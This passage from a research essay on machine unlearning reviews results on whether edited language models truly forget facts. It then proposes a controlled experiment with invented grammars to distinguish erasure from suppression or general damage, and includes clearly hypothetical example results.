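where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ summarise the layer's inputs for the target and the other material, and † denotes a kind of matrix inverse. In the simplest case, where the input directions don't mix, a direction with 9 units of target activity and 1 unit of other activity loses 90 percent of its weight. With the amounts reversed, it loses 10 percent.

On the TOFU benchmark, the edited model scored 0.028 for exact memorisation of the unwanted answers, while the best competing method scored 0.095. It did worse on a privacy score where the retrained model gets 1, scoring 0.65 while the best competitor scored 0.95. These results measure outputs, not relearning. The method also finds the weights that currently process the target, which may differ from those that changed when the network learned it. Subtracting the weights it finds could therefore block access to a trace stored elsewhere.

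Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, applied these edits one after another to three small models and found that removed facts can partly return. In one model, removing a fact about the Eiffel Tower lowered the typical probability of each token in the right answer from about 95 percent to 0.01 percent. After Schessl removed two other facts, that probability rose to 0.8 percent, about 60 times higher but still far too low for the model to give the answer. The order of edits had a larger effect. In another model, the typical probability for a fact about the Colosseum was 43 percent or 0.15 percent, depending on whether Schessl removed the Eiffel Tower fact or the Louvre fact first. Each figure comes from a single run.

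To check a map of this kind, researchers need a model whose storage sites they already know. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by choosing the sites before training. They divided invented people into six groups and assigned each group a randomly scattered 5 percent of the eligible weights, the only ones that training on that group's personal details could change. They then scored how well an unlearning method's changes targeted the assigned weights, where 0.5 is chance. SimNPO, a leading method, scored 0.515. A simple method that was given the sites scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, its model leaked fewer email addresses than SimNPO's, but the two methods were equally good at preventing leaks of numerical details such as phone numbers.

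Knowing where a fact is stored doesn't always show where to intervene. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts at known sites and located them almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on the same kind of scale. The storage site was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. Changing a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, worked better for 35 of the 36, wherever the fact was stored. Qian and colleagues judge an intervention by how much it makes a model forget and how little it harms the model otherwise, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to bring the information back. Changing the storage site may therefore matter more for lasting removal than for the immediate loss of an answer.

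### A design with an invented skill

The target should be a skill that no existing text teaches, so that a reference model never trained on it is easy to obtain. The invented grammars in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* are suitable. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into two symbols, and each of those expands into two more, until there are 16 visible ones. With 24 symbols and six possible expansions for each, the grammar allows about 11 trillion sentences. That is too many for a small model to memorise, so it has to learn the rules.

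For each of ten random seeds, the experimenters would train two small transformers from the same starting weights. One learns English and two invented languages, A and B. The other, the reference, learns English and B, with extra English in place of A. A and B use the same visible symbols, so the reference lacks only A's rules. In half the seeds, A and B swap roles, in case one is easier to learn. A third language, C, appears only in the final tests.

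The experiment then has four steps:

1. **Reminder.** The experimenters run 2,000 sentences in A, 2,000 sentences in B, or 2,000 random strings of symbols through a copy of the full model. Random strings serve as the condition in which no skill is reactivated. For each weight, the experimenters multiply its value by its gradient, which estimates how much the error would change without that weight. They list the top 5 percent but change nothing yet.
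2. **Disruption.** They add noise to the listed weights, set them to 0, or replace them with new random values. In other copies, they make equally large changes to the same number of unlisted weights in the same layers. One copy stays undisrupted.
3. **Repair.** Every copy, and the reference, receives the same short training on English.
4. **Tests.** The experimenters measure accuracy, try to restore A without teaching it, apply probes, and time how quickly each model learns A and C.

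Crossing three reminders, three disruptions and two locations gives 18 combinations. Adding the undisrupted copy makes 19 conditions, and running each with ten seeds gives 190 models to test. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also compared equal numbers of weights, testing its choices of parameters against random choices of the same size. Qian and colleagues gave competing interventions the same optimiser state, training batches and random numbers, and doing the same here would prevent accidental differences between interventions.

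To stand in for a delay between the reminder and the disruption, some copies would receive 500 or 5,000 steps of English training. The experimenters would then disrupt either the weights on the original list or those on a new one. If disruption works only with the new list, the original list is out of date, which explains the result without assuming that an unstable period has ended.

The undisrupted copy needs the same delay, because long training can destroy a skill by itself. In the invented-grammar experiments, tripling the learning rate made the unwanted behaviour disappear about three times sooner and the underlying representations deteriorate about nine times sooner. A steady gradient removes the behaviour, while random variation between batches degrades the representations.

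**Lingering state.** To test whether the reminder only shows where A is stored or also makes it unstable, the experimenters would give the list made from one copy to a twin that had no reminder. The twins must give identical results in the main experiment, so this checks the software. A further test would let the reminder's gradients enter Adam's running averages and then disrupt A by training on scrambled sentences. The twin would receive the same training without the reminder in its averages. If any difference between them fades over the roughly 700 steps it takes for a past gradient's weight in v, the average of squared gradients, to halve, Adam's averages are enough to explain it.

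Savings on A would count as equivalent to the reference's only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lay between −0.10 and 0.10. A result that does not differ significantly from 0 is not enough, because a small, noisy experiment can easily produce one. If savings vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, ten seeds give an interval of about ±0.06, so an average of 0.03 would pass. Four seeds give about ±0.12, so even an average of 0 would fail.

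The design meets most of the criteria for inferring reconsolidation blockade from behaviour, but E has no good equivalent:

| Criterion | Equivalent in the model experiment |
|---|---|
| A: wait until the first consolidation is over | Train until performance on A stops improving, then reset the optimiser |
| B: test the reminder and intervention together and apart | Compare all three reminders, with and without disruption |
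| C: intervene after the reminder | Save the list of weights before disrupting anything |
| D: vary the delay | Insert 0, 500 or 5,000 steps of English |
| E: find memory intact at first and impaired later | None in the main experiment, because changing weights takes effect at once |
| F: test a memory that the reminder did not reactivate | Test B after a reminder in A, and the reverse |
| G: wait longer and use recovery tests | Train on unrelated text, round the weights and measure relearning |

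### Checks to make before the main experiment

The Leuven group's failed replications left open whether the reminders had destabilised the rats' memories. Experiments on people have the same problem. *Differential Left Hippocampal Activation during Retrieval with Different Types of Reminders* compared three kinds of reminder, and only the one that included something unpredictable left learned associations open to interference. The model experiment therefore needs a check on the reminder that doesn't depend on whether A is later lost.

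The experimenters could make two lists of weights from separate halves of the reminder sentences. Two random lists of 5 percent would share about 5 percent of their members, so the two lists for A should overlap far more than that, and more than either overlaps with a list for B. The experimenters should also repeat the procedure on models in which training on language A could change only known weights, as in *LACUNA*. If the lists miss those weights, a failure to erase A in the main experiment would be weak evidence about reactivation.

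The same models provide a positive control for erasure. Resetting all the weights that A was allowed to change should bring savings close to 0. If it doesn't, either other weights also store A or the relearning test is faulty. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) describes an even clearer case, a memory that stores facts as a sum. Subtracting one fact reduced its recall to chance, about 4 percent, and left the other four facts intact. As a control for suppression, the experimenters could change only a model's last layer so that the model stops producing A. Savings should then be high.

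Researchers also need to run the experiment on a network known to have an unstable period, to check that the experiment can detect one. Following Helfer and Shultz, they could split each weight into a lasting part and a short-lived part, so that a reminder moves strength from the lasting part to the short-lived part and a second process has to move it back. Blocking that process should cause a loss only after a reminder. *Consolidator* (2026) describes another candidate, a model with a separate learned step that turns short-term state into persistent memory. Detecting an unstable period in either network would not show that ordinary networks have one.

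Before training the main models, the team should register its list size, relearning thresholds, equivalence margin and rules for excluding failed runs. Another group should then write its own code and train its own models, because rerunning the original files would mainly confirm the original calculations.

### What each outcome would look like

The table compares an altered model with the never-trained reference after both have had the same repair training:

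| Measurement | Erasure | Suppression | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | As low as the reference | As low as the reference, or nearly | Low |
| Savings on A | Within 0.10 of 0 | Well above 0 | Near 0 or negative |
| Restoration by rounding or unrelated training | No more than in the reference | Often some return of A | Little or none |
| Probes for A's hidden symbols | Within the range of the ten references | Often above that range | Often below it |
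| Accuracy on B and English | Close to the reference | Close to the reference | Lower |
| Speed of learning C | Same as the reference | Same as the reference | Slower |

If savings on A are near 0, the experimenters can use language C to tell erasure from damage, because a damaged model should also learn C slowly. They should calculate savings at 50, 70 and 90 percent accuracy so that the result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

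Suppose the team carries out the experiment and obtains these results when it replaces weights with new random values. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences the model completes without breaking a rule, and relearning ends at 90 percent:

| Reminder | Weights replaced | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Steps to relearn A | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96 | 95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Language A | Listed | 1 | 91 | 1,300 | 0.35 |
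| Language A | Elsewhere | 78 | 80 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Language B | Listed | 88 | 2 | 60 | 0.97 |
| Random symbols | Listed | 62 | 60 | 240 | 0.88 |
| Never-trained reference | None | 0 | 95 | 2,000 | 0 by definition |

The reminders clearly showed which weights each capability depended on. Replacing the weights listed for A removed A and largely spared B, while replacing those listed for B removed B and largely spared A. Equal changes to other weights harmed A much less. General damage can't explain the loss either if the models that lost A learn C almost as quickly as the reference models, in 2,050 steps compared with 2,000.

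But the team could not call A erased. With a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds, the 90 percent interval for savings runs from 0.29 to 0.41, far outside the margin. Suppose also that rounding the weights to 4 bits raises accuracy on A only from 1 to 2 percent, but a probe for A's hidden symbols scores 58 percent, compared with 41 to 47 percent in the ten references. The team would have missed what survived if it had measured only accuracy, before and after rounding.

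The delayed copies help explain what the reminder did. Suppose that after 5,000 steps of English, the old list still reduces accuracy on A to 3 percent and a new list reduces it to 1 percent. The old list would be slightly out of date, but nothing would suggest that A was briefly vulnerable and then became stable again. The conclusion would be that the reminder located much of what A depended on, and that replacing those weights still left the model a substantial head start in relearning A.

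The remaining head start might come from weights just below the 5 percent cut-off. The team could try listing the top 10 percent, but it should register this as a new experiment with new seeds, because otherwise it could keep enlarging the list until savings happened to fall inside the margin.
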